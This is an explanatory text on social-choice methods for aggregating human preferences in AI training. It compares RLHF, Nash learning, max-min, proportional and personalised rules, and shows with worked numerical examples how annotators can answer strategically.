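Ranking the responses is only half of the process, because the developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring ones. Usually the model earns the reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is a measure of distance between probabilities called the KL divergence, divided by a number *β* that the developer chooses. The best the model can do is to produce each response with a probability proportional to

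(its starting probability) × e^(*β* × its reward).

Suppose there are only two responses, 60% of members prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the starting model produces them equally often. A's reward is then 0.41 higher than B's, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 for every unit of *β*.

| *β* | How often the model produces A | How often it produces B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
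| 10 | 98% | 2% |

A 60% majority can thus end up with nearly all of the model's responses. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this and attributes it to bias from the KL penalty. The outcome also depends on the starting model. If it had produced A only 20% of the time, training with *β* at 1 would raise that to 27%, well short of the 60% who prefer A.

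Whether collapse is a fault depends on the standard the developer has chosen. If one response is accurate and the other is wrong, the model should give the accurate one every time. But on a contested question, collapse means that the responses do not represent each group in proportion to its size.

Optimisation amplifies whichever response has the highest reward, which may not be the majority's favourite. In the full example with three responses, the reward for B, setting out both sides, is 0.31 points higher than the reward for A, giving the AI's own view. That lead depended on how often the AI declined during data collection. Starting from equal probabilities and with *β* at 10, the model gives B about 95% of the time and A less than 5% of the time, although 60% of members prefer A.

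*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty, intended to make the model's probabilities match people's preferences. With two responses, if 60% of people prefer A to B, the model should give A 60% of the time and B 40%. With more responses, a match may be impossible. Xiao and colleagues proved that the probabilities can match every pairwise preference only when the Bradley–Terry model fits those preferences exactly, and it does not fit the hundred members' preferences. All of them prefer B to C, so the model could never decline. But forty of them prefer C to A, so it would also have to decline two times for every three that it gave its own view.

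## Choosing a different rule, and what each one favours

Standard training makes the hundred members' AI set out both sides (B), because B has the highest average win rate. A developer could combine the members' answers using another rule and get a different AI. The main alternatives are to follow majorities, maximise average welfare, protect the worst-off or represent groups proportionally.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

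Following majorities is easy when one option beats all the others and hard when there is a cycle. A maximal lottery covers both cases by choosing at random where it has to. Let *M*(*y*, *z*) be the share of members who prefer *y* to *z* minus the share who prefer *z* to *y*, and let *p*(*y*) be the probability that a lottery gives to response *y*. The lottery *p* is maximal if, for every other lottery *q*,

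Σ *p*(*y*) *q*(*z*) *M*(*y*, *z*) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. If someone draws one response from *p* and one from *q*, then on average at least as many members prefer the one from *p*. Such a lottery always exists. It is the best strategy in a game where two players each name a response and the loser pays the winner the size of the majority.

In the 60/40 example, A (the AI gives its own view) beats both alternatives by 20 percentage points, so the lottery always picks A, no matter how often C (the AI declines) appears in the data. This is an advantage over standard training.

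The cycle among the 34, 33 and 33 members works like rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes. A beats B by 34 points, B beats C by 34 and C beats A by 32. The lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C. An opponent who always names A gains nothing on average, because B comes up 32% of the time and loses to A by 34 points, while C comes up 34% of the time and beats A by 32.

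*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes this rule as a replacement for RLHF and proves that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates it. Nash learning does without a score for each response. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, and then looks for the language model *π* that solves

max over *π* of the min over *π*′ of *P*(*π* ≻ *π*′),

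where *P*(*π* ≻ *π*′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from *π* to one from a rival model *π*′. In practice, the language model trains against versions of itself. Since no single score has to fit all the comparisons, a cycle causes no contradiction.

The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule to satisfy counterparts of Arrow's main conditions. That is a strong argument for using them if a developer wants to follow majorities. But the forty members who rank A last then get A every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bare majority is enough to produce this kind of outcome. With two responses and a split of 50.1% to 49.9%, both RLHF and Nash learning always choose the response the larger group prefers, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result.

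Kim and colleagues note that maximal lotteries can also lower an option's chance of winning when it becomes more popular. Suppose ten of the members who rank C, A, B had ranked C, B, A instead. A's majority over B would shrink to 14 points, and the lottery would give A 42.5%, B 40% and C 17.5%. If those ten members then move A up from last place to second, A's share drops from 42.5% to 34%, and the gain goes to C, which beats A.

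Exact copies of a response do not affect the other responses' chances, but almost identical versions can, according to the survey by Halpern and colleagues. Language models often produce such near-copies, so the protection against copies is weaker in practice than in theory.

### Average welfare and the cost of not seeing it

Majorities take no account of how much people care. Here are two sets of ratings, from 0 to 1, that fit the same 60/40 rankings:

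| | A: gives its own view | B: sets out both sides | C: declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The forty care more** | | | |
| Rating by the sixty | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rating by the forty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| **The sixty care more** | | | |
| Rating by the sixty | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rating by the forty | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

B has the highest average welfare when the forty care more, and A does when the sixty care more, but the rankings are the same in both cases. Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose as a result. It is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the rule delivers, in the worst case consistent with the rule's information.

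If these were the only two possible cases, always choosing A would have a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9, and always choosing B would have a distortion of 0.64/0.18, or about 3.6. Choosing A about 60% of the time and B otherwise limits the distortion to 1.4 in both cases. Randomising can therefore be a sensible hedge even for a developer who cares only about the average.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out the distortion of RLHF and Nash learning. They assume that each user rates every response between 0 and 1 and chooses *y* over *z* with probability *σ*(*η*(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))), where *u* is the user's rating and *σ* is the Bradley–Terry curve. *η* is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose the response they rate higher. They also assume that the developer has unlimited comparisons from randomly drawn users, and they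 analyse one prompt at a time.

Under this model, members choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices show how much they care. In the case where the forty care more, the sixty rate A only 0.1 above B. With *η* set to 5, the sixty choose A 62% of the time and the forty almost never do. Only 38% of all choices favour A, although 60% of members prefer it, and RLHF and Nash learning both pick B, which has the highest average rating. When the sixty care more, 70% of choices favour A and both methods pick A. But if members always choose the response they rate higher, the comparisons are the same in both cases, and RLHF always picks B while Nash learning always picks A.

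Hesitation does not reveal everything. If each user gives one comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D*(*η*) = (*η*/2) × (1 + e^(−*η*)) / (1 − e^(−*η*))

once there are many possible responses. Nash learning achieves exactly this. RLHF without a limit on how far the model may move has a distortion of at most *D*(*η*)², and of at least about *η* when *η* is large.

| *η* | Chance of choosing a response rated 1 over one rated 0 | Nash learning, the best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
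|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee for Nash learning has a short proof. A user's chance of choosing *y* over *z* exceeds a half by at most

(*η*/4) × *u*(*y*) − (*σ*(*η*) − ½) × *u*(*z*).

The first coefficient, *η*/4, is the slope of the curve where two responses have equal ratings, which is its steepest point. The second, *σ*(*η*) − ½, is the curve's total rise from there to where the ratings differ by a full point. Averaging over users turns the ratings into average welfare. Nash learning's lottery wins at least half its comparisons against every alternative, including the one with the highest average welfare. The lottery's welfare times *η*/4 must therefore be at least the best welfare times (*σ*(*η*) − ½). The first coefficient divided by the second is *D*(*η*).

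To show that no rule can do better, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons split 50 to 50 for every pair of responses. If *η* is 5, for example, about 2.5% of users rate one response at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else rates that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The split is even because the few strong preferences exactly offset the many weak ones. That one response gives 2.5 times as much average welfare as any other, but no rule can identify it from the comparisons.

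Developers normally keep the trained model close to its starting behaviour. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under this limit, if the comparison is with the best model that stays equally close, but RLHF's does not. In one construction, a response Z appears in almost every comparison, but the starting model almost never produces it, so training can only shift the model between X and Y. Most users rate Z at 1, X slightly above 0 and Y at 0. A tiny minority rates Y at 1 and the others at 0. X and Y both lose to Z nearly every time, but the minority's votes make Y lose slightly less often, so Y gets a higher fitted score. With *η* at 10 and X rated at 0.1, a minority of two users in 10,000 is enough to cause this. RLHF then moves the model towards Y, which gives about a five-hundredth of X's average welfare.

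This happens only if Z appears more than 20,000 times as often as X or Y, which would be a strange dataset. RLHF's distortion has no limit for some uneven ways of choosing which pairs to compare, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad it can be when the comparisons come from the same model that training starts with. They are also concerned about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by the same statistical fit, because it compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

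These worst cases do not show that Nash learning gives higher welfare on ordinary data. The analysis also depends on treating inconsistent choices as a sign of weak preferences, but an annotator who cares a great deal may choose inconsistently because they are tired.

### Protecting the worst-off

Max-min training looks for the lottery *p* that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

max over *p* of the min over groups *g* of *W*_*g*(*p*),

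where *W*_*g*(*p*) is the average welfare of group *g*. When the forty care more, B alone gives the sixty 0.5 and the forty 1. Mixing in some A raises the sixty and lowers the forty until they meet at 0.545, with 45% A and 55% B. So the sixty gain less than 0.05 each, and the forty lose more than 0.45. When the sixty care more, the rule picks A only 18% of the time and B 82%, and average welfare is 0.26, compared with 0.64 for A.

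The size of the groups doesn't affect this calculation. With 99 members in one camp and one in the other, the same ratings would produce the same lottery. The rule also relies heavily on comparing one person's ratings with another's, so someone who rates everything low automatically becomes the person to protect. Someone also has to define the groups, and applying max-min between men and women could leave a minority that includes both men and women badly off.

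A milder way to favour the worst-off is to maximise the product of the members' welfare, which economists call Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning). Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the product is higher for the response that treats everybody alike. For the hundred members, maximising the product selects B when the forty care more. When the sixty care more, it gives A 86% and B 14%, with an average of 0.57. Unlike max-min, this rule depends on how many people are in each camp.

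The method that Wojtowicz and colleagues published in August 2026 lets the developer set the amount of protection directly. It combines the estimates of how much each person values each feature with a model's impact, which lists how much more of each feature the model's chosen responses contain than responses chosen by coin toss would. If a model's responses state an opinion 30 percentage points more often than chance, and a person values stated opinions at 2, that person gains 0.6. A person's welfare is the sum of these gains across features, so it is a linear function of the impact. The set of achievable impacts is convex, so any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Finding the model with the highest average welfare, subject to a minimum for each person, is then a standard linear optimisation problem. Every achievable impact in the interior of the set corresponds to one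 setting of the model's weights on those features, so the developer can turn the solution back into a model.

Max-min is the special case in which the developer sets everyone's floor as high as possible. Lower floors reduce average welfare less. If the sixty care more, a floor of 0.2 leads to A and B each half the time, and average welfare is 0.41 instead of 0.26. The floor could also be zero, so that nobody does worse than under a coin toss, or a fraction of the most that each person could gain.

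The method requires knowing who made which choices. It also assumes that the developer knows which questions the model will face, which is doubtful for a general chatbot.

### Giving each group its share

A proportional rule would give A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly drawn member would, does this exactly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, a proportional rule, can lose almost all achievable welfare when a few people care a great deal about something and nearly everybody else mildly prefers the opposite. That pattern did not arise in their four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the loss was limited. In the kidney and food data, people mostly differed in how much they cared rather than in which option they preferred.

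Proportionality also gives every group its share regardless of what the group wants. If 5% of members want a chatbot to repeat a medical myth, a proportional chatbot repeats it in one out of twenty conversations.

The rule has a practical problem as well, because ordinary comparison data do not show how many people rank each response first. Here are two groups of members:

| | Half the members | The other half | First choices |
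|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody puts B first | A, B, C | C, B, A | A and C |
| Nobody puts A first | B, A, C | C, A, B | B and C |

Every head-to-head vote is a tie in both groups. A rule that uses only the results of these votes must treat the groups identically, so it cannot give each camp its exact share in both.

Kim and colleagues respond by working out which shares of first choices are possible. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its share cannot exceed its worst head-to-head result. In the 60/40 example, A's worst result is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so each share must equal its limit. The cycle of 34, 33 and 33 members also allows only one set of shares. But in the two tied groups, each response could have any share up to 50%.

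Their method builds a lottery from the set of possible shares. They require each response's probability to be at least some fraction *α* of its true share of first choices:

*π*(*y*) ≥ *α* × *w*(*y*),

where *π*(*y*) is the probability of response *y*, *w*(*y*) is the share of members who rank it first, and *α* lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the members' preferences. Neither standard RLHF nor Nash learning can promise this for any positive *α*, since both can give a large minority nothing. An adjustable version of the method moves gradually from proportional shares towards always choosing the Condorcet winner. The guarantee covers first choices only, so a response that everybody ranks second may get nothing.

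RLHF can be closer to proportional than people tend to think. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities fitted to anonymous comparisons. They prove that each person's expected welfare is the same as if the model responded like a randomly drawn annotator, provided that people's preferences depend linearly on the chosen features and the training questions match those in use. This corresponds to the weakest setting in the earlier example of preference collapse, where 60% support produced 60% of responses.

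### Reward ensembles that keep the disagreement

A single reward function has to settle every disagreement before training starts. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose fitting several reward functions with different weights. For each pair of responses, the weighted share of reward functions that prefer *y* to *z* should match the share of people who do. If *p̂* is the first share and *p** the second, the ensemble is *ε*-calibrated when

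the average of (*p̂* − *p**)² ≤ *ε*

over prompts and pairs of responses.

For the hundred members, a single reward function with the ranking A, B, C has an average squared error of about 0.11, because it treats two 60/40 splits as unanimous. Adding a second function with the ranking B, C, A and giving the two weights of 0.6 and 0.4 brings the error to zero. In general, the number of reward functions needed to reach an error of *ε* grows only in proportion to 1/*ε*, however many people there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so the procedure adds reward models one at a time, training each on the error that remains and then adjusting the weights. The resulting ensembles had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function.

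An ensemble does not settle what the AI should do. Each reward function produces its own version of the language model, and the developer then has three options:

- show the user responses from all the versions, or merge them into one statement;
- pick the version that best matches what the user says they want;
- pick a version at random according to the weights.

With the hundred members, the last option gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, like random dictatorship.

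Some reward functions in the ensemble may be extreme. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each one disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair, and call it an outlier if it disagrees more than twice as often as the best possible function. They prove that removing outliers does limited damage to calibration. A large minority's ranking is fairly safe from removal. The ranking of the sixty disagrees with a random member 27% of the time and that of the forty 40% of the time, which is well short of double. However, the theorem guarantees little for deeply divided groups. If even the best function disagrees with people 30% of the time, an outlier has to disagree more than 60% of the time, and at that threshold the theorem doesn't rule out an ensemble made up entirely of outliers.

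A calibrated ensemble can also match the percentages in a group's votes while misrepresenting what its members disagree about. In the group where nobody puts A first, an ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A matches every tied vote. Choosing between these two versions at random would still produce A half the time.

### What a second comparison reveals

The developer can resolve this by asking each person to compare both A with B and B with C. Everyone who chooses A over B also chooses B over C in the group where nobody puts B first, but C over B in the group where nobody puts A first. Each question still splits both groups 50 to 50, but the groups have no pair of answers in common.

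| | A over B, then B over C | A over B, then C over B | B over A, then B over C | B over A, then C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody puts B first | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Nobody puts A first | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Asking each person two questions instead of one shows which answers go together, and so what kinds of people there are, as well as how common each answer is. Asking related questions also distinguishes an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one when both split 50 to 50, because indifferent people's answers look unconnected while each camp's answers form a pattern.

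In two papers, Halpern and colleagues prove that when preferences depend linearly on known features, one comparison per person cannot show which of two responses a more egalitarian standard favours. Under mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full distribution of preferences, so the developer can apply whichever standard it likes. Other work finds that asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals almost as much, and that the time people take to choose partly indicates how strongly they feel.

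Collecting two answers from each person helps only if the dataset records which answers came from the same person, as PRISM and Community Alignment do, and the rule uses that information. RLHF and Nash learning use only the totals. Gölz and colleagues show that their limit on distortion therefore still applies to both methods, however many comparisons each person makes. The limit also applies to every rule that gives little weight to an option that loses all its head-to-head votes.

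Asking each person a second question seems to be the cheapest improvement available. It costs much less than recruiting a second person, and many annotators already answer dozens of questions. But the theorems assume that people have stable preferences of a fairly simple form, which may not hold across very different prompts.

### Giving different users different models

If one person's AI affects nobody else, the group doesn't need a common choice. The sixty can have an AI that gives its own view, and the forty can have one that sets out both sides. Average welfare is then 0.76 when the forty care more and 0.72 when the sixty do, both higher than any single behaviour achieves.

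A separate model for each user would need far more data than most users provide. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, personalisation methods usually adjust a shared model using a few numbers for each user, estimated from a handful of choices. A developer can also personalise by group, but people belong to several groups at once. Twenty overlapping groups could produce about a million combinations, each needing separate training.

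Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose an algorithm that avoids this problem. It keeps one lottery over responses for each group, and each user gets a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. When a user compares two responses, the algorithm updates the lotteries of all that user's groups. It also gives more weight to a group whose own lottery would have done better than the mixture. With enough comparisons, the best possible guarantee, *D*(*η*), holds within every group at once. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the model is free to produce, the group's distortion approaches 1.

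Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured welfare using the ratings of people who were not in the training data. One of the six overlapping groups was everyone, and the others were defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. The table gives the average distortion for the group that fared worst.

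| | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised welfare across the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. The theory guarantees nothing when comparisons are free of noise, as they were in these tests, but the results were similar when Brodkey and colleagues added noise. However, they did not train a language model, and they picked the groups partly because the groups' tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that treats groups differently. The personas are also a poor substitute for people.

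Coffee is an ideal case for personalisation because each person's choice affects only them. The welfare measure that Brodkey and colleagues use counts only what each user gets from the AI's responses to them. In the earlier example, a personalised AI would give A to the sixty who preferred it, and the preferences of the fifty non-users, who all preferred B, would not count. Even where the effects on others are small, a model that always agrees with its user may reinforce that user's opinions, so some researchers want to limit personalisation.

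### Matching rules to standards

The table applies each rule to the hundred members, assuming each member always chooses the response they rate higher. Average welfare is in brackets. Standard training, Nash learning and proportional rules need only comparisons, but the rules that maximise an average or protect the worst-off need ratings, or several linked answers from each person.

| Rule | Standard it serves | If the forty care more | If the sixty care more |
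|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | None of the four exactly; it favours broadly acceptable responses | B (0.70) | B (0.18) |
| Maximal lottery or Nash learning | Following majorities | A (0.36) | A (0.64) |
| Highest average rating | Average welfare | B (0.70) | A (0.64) |
| Highest average rating with a floor of 0.2 | Average welfare, with some protection for the worst-off | B (0.70) | A 50%, B 50% (0.41) |
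| Max-min | Protecting the worst-off | A 45%, B 55% (0.55) | A 18%, B 82% (0.26) |
| Proportional rule, or a random draw from an ensemble | Representing groups in proportion | A 60%, B 40% (0.50) | A 60%, B 40% (0.46) |
| Personalisation | All four, but only where one user's AI does not affect other people | A for the sixty, B for the forty (0.76) | A for the sixty, B for the forty (0.72) |

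## Guarding against strategic answers

The comparison of rules so far assumed that members answer honestly, but a member who knows the rule can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Of the hundred members in the earlier example, sixty rank the AI's possible behaviours A (gives its own view), B (sets out both sides), C (declines), and forty rank them B, C, A. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B beats A by 140 points to 120. The sixty can make A win if 21 of them falsely rank C above B.

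| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
| 21 of the sixty rank C above B | 120 | 119 | 61 | A |
| All sixty rank C above B | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |
| All sixty do so, and the forty rank C first | 120 | 40 | 140 | C |

The same lie works in standard RLHF. The 21 members compare A with its rivals honestly but falsely choose refusals over balanced answers (B). This lowers B's average win rate from 70% to 59.5%, just below A's 60%.

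This isn't obviously bad, since most members prefer A. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, acknowledge that some writers don't see strategic voting as a threat to democracy. They also list its drawbacks: the organiser never learns what people really wanted, well-informed voters gain an advantage over others, and everyone wastes effort on tactics. The first drawback is especially serious for an AI, because a reward model applies what it learns to other prompts. The 21 false answers would make it rate refusals more highly than members do, even on questions where nobody meant to lie.

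Lying can also backfire. If more than forty of the sixty lie, the forty can respond by ranking C first. The AI then declines to answer, even though all hundred members would prefer it to set out both sides.

### Why no reasonable rule is immune

A rule is strategyproof if no participant ever gains by answering untruthfully, whatever the others do. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost no rule has this property. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that use members' rankings to pick a single winner, without any element of chance, and that accept every possible ranking. Any such rule has at least one of these defects:

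- one fixed member always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes;
- no more than two options can ever win;
- in some situation, some member gains by lying.

The proof connects lying to Arrow's theorem. Suppose a strategyproof rule picks A, and one member then changes their ballot without moving any option from below A to above it. A must still win. To see why, suppose another option X won instead. If the first ballot ranks X above A, a member who really holds that ranking would gain by submitting the second ballot. If the first ballot ranks X below A, so does the second, and a member who really holds the second ranking would gain by submitting the first.

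If every member puts A and B in the top two places, then by the same reasoning the winner depends only on how members order A and B. Repeating this for every pair gives a collective ranking that satisfies Arrow's conditions, including independence. With three or more possible winners, the ranking must therefore follow a dictator.

Asking for something other than rankings does not help, because Gibbard's proof covers any set of possible answers. For example, people can exaggerate when they are asked to rate options by how strongly they feel. In the earlier case where the forty care more, honest ratings give B the highest average. But if the sixty claim to rate A at 1 and B at 0, A wins by 0.60 to 0.40, as it would in a majority vote. The forty already rate B at 1 and A at 0, so they cannot respond by exaggerating.

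Leaving part of the decision to chance helps only a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategyproof random rule is a lottery over rules where only one member's ballot matters and rules where only two fixed options can win. The result assumes that members rank the options without ties and want the best outcome on average.

Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly drawn ballot, is of the first kind. Another strategyproof method draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. For the hundred members, A wins two of the three pairs and B wins the third. But a random pair can leave out an option that everyone prefers to both. The only strategyproof rules that never choose an option when everyone prefers another are lotteries over dictators, such as random dictatorship.

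A random ballot can still make everyone worse off than a compromise would. If two members each rate their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.9, each expects 0.5 from the draw, so both prefer the compromise. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof rule that always avoids such losses must have a fixed dictator.

Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that Gibbard's result also means no strategyproof rule always picks the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries always pick that winner when there is one, so members can manipulate them. In the cycle of 34, 33 and 33 members, the lottery gives A 34%, B 32% and C 34%. If 18 of the 34 who rank A, B, C claim to prefer B to A, B beats both A and C, so the lottery always picks B. The 18 gain if they rate B closer to A than to C.

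### Questions with a single scale

The theorem covers only rules that accept every possible ranking, so strategyproof rules can still exist when preferences follow a known pattern. Suppose five members want a chatbot's bluntness set at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. The average and the median are both 5. If the member who wants 8 says 10, the average rises to 5.4 but the median stays at 5. That member could move the median only by claiming to want less than 5, which would lower it.

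Conitzer and Walsh note that this median rule is strategyproof, but a developer can't make preferences fit a single scale. Rejecting ballots that don't fit would force some members to lie.

Computational difficulty might also deter strategic answers. For some voting rules, finding a lie that benefits the voter is intractable in the worst case. But worst cases may be unusual, and Conitzer and Walsh describe algorithms that often find such lies quickly. Computational difficulty is a weak defence when the list of options is short, because a member ranking three behaviours has only six possible ballots to try.

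### Strategic annotators in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how lying annotators can affect training. In the paper's setup, each of *k* annotators values a response by a weighted sum of its features and judges a fixed set of *n* comparisons. Honest annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own weights, while strategic ones choose as if they had other weights, to steer the finished model towards what they want. The developer estimates each annotator's weights and tries to maximise average welfare.

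They proved that an existing method for maximising average welfare can be manipulated, using an example with two annotators and two features. The features could be directness and balance, with annotator 1 caring only about directness and annotator 2 only about balance. Response P scores 0.5 on both features, while response Q scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on balance.

| | Value of P | Value of Q |
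|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 1, pretending to dislike balance | 0 | 0.75 |
| New total | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the choice from P to Q, which raises annotator 1's real welfare from 0.5 to 0.75. An annotator can also gain from a similar lie under max-min training.

One liar can also destroy almost all the welfare that the method would otherwise achieve. In one version of the construction, nine annotators each gain 1 from P, and a tenth gains only 0.01, from Q. Q also has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about. The tenth annotator pretends to love this feature as strongly as the method allows, which is nine times as strongly as the others feel about anything. That matches the other nine annotators combined, so Q's reported total slightly exceeds P's, and real total welfare falls from about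 9 to 0.01. In this model, strong feelings show up as consistent choices, so the liar just has to choose the response with more of that feature every time.

Preventing lies altogether can reduce welfare just as much. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* annotators achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all rate the same second choice at 0.99. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a random ballot always picks somebody's favourite, worth about 1. Holding a vote between two fixed options does no better when there are many options, because the two will usually not include the one everybody likes.

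This bound is not very informative about ordinary disagreements. With a hundred annotators, it allows a loss of 99%, but for the hundred members, a random ballot achieves about 71% of the best average welfare, whether the forty or the sixty care more.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the worst case by assuming more about the problem. It estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the most pessimistic medians within those margins. They assume that the developer can adjust each feature independently, so the method increases a feature if its median weight is positive and reduces it if negative. Annotators who exaggerate a weight do not change its sign, and those who reverse the sign can only push the result away from what they want.

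If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. With estimated weights, lying can gain an annotator at most an amount proportional to

*κ* × √(*d*/*n*),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of features and *κ* measures how poorly the annotator's comparisons cover the behaviours the model might adopt. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The comparisons must cover bad behaviours as well as good ones, since a lie could steer the model towards any of them.

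The claim that the method approaches the highest average welfare is weaker. It assumes that the median weight approaches the average as the number of annotators grows, which is true for symmetrically distributed weights but not in general. If sixty annotators give stated opinions a weight of 0.1 and forty give them −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34. The method would make the AI opinionated however many annotators the developer recruited in those proportions. The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful, since a response can't be very short and also cover every viewpoint. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested none of this experimentally. Even so, the median is a reasonable way to limit exaggeration if the developer accepts losing some information about how much people care.

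### Making dishonesty costly

A developer can make false answers less worthwhile for the people who give them, without changing how the answers are combined. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that serves several people without knowing what they want. Someone who is the only person an AI assists has every reason to teach it their real preferences, but when it assists several people, each has a reason to pull it towards their own.

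In Fickinger and colleagues' main setting, people first do a task, and the AI learns from watching them. It then acts to maximise their total welfare. If the AI matches the average of what it sees, a person can work out exactly how much to exaggerate. Suppose three people show an AI how cautious to be on a scale from 0 to 10. Two demonstrate 4 and 5, and the third wants 6. The third can bring the average to 6 by demonstrating 9. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can compute the best false demonstration efficiently even in more complicated tasks.

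Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI learn from actions that matter to the person performing them. The weight *β* is how much people care about the direct results of their own demonstration, relative to what the AI does later. In a one-step task with whole-number rewards from 0 to *M*, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least *β* and gains at most *M*, so honesty is best when *β* is greater than *M*. They call such an arrangement collegial.

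Smaller penalties also discourage strategic answers. Suppose three voters each vote for one of three options, with ties broken at random. If the other two split their votes between a voter's second and third choices, that voter can create a three-way tie by voting honestly or make their second choice win outright. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a voter's best vote depends on the others' votes for a third of possible preferences. If voters also receive the option they vote for, and care about it as much as the group's result, the share falls to a ninth.

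They argue that pranksters would not have corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences. Work accounts would plausibly deter pranksters, but people at work also hide honest opinions that might get them into trouble.

The remedy is also hard to apply to general chatbots. An annotator who picks the worse of two responses does not have to use it. A developer could learn from the choices people make while using the AI for their own work, when a false choice would leave them with a worse answer. But an earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), notes that the demonstration matters relatively less the more often the AI acts afterwards. A user loses little by accepting one bad answer to influence a model that will respond to millions of questions.

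Charging people for their influence discourages lying more directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals for doing this in RLHF, many based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each person pays for the loss their answer causes others. Suppose one member would pay $10 to have B instead of A, while two others would pay $3 and $4 to have A instead of B. B wins, and the first member pays $7, the amount the others lose. If the member who values A at $3 claimed it was worth $7, A would win, but that member would owe $6, the net loss to the other two, for something worth $3.

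Honesty is therefore best for each person acting alone. But if the two who prefer A each claim it is worth $20, A wins and neither pays anything, because A would still have won if either had been absent. The mechanism also measures how much people care by how much they are willing to pay, so it favours the rich.

Quadratic voting is a related system in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. Giving everyone the same budget of voting credits would remove the advantage of wealth, but it would not stop someone with ten accounts from buying one vote on each, for a tenth of what ten votes would cost on a single account. Fickinger and colleagues leave payments out of their analysis, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. That is probably true of public consultations, since charging people to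 state their values would discourage many from taking part.

### How much a liar can achieve in practice

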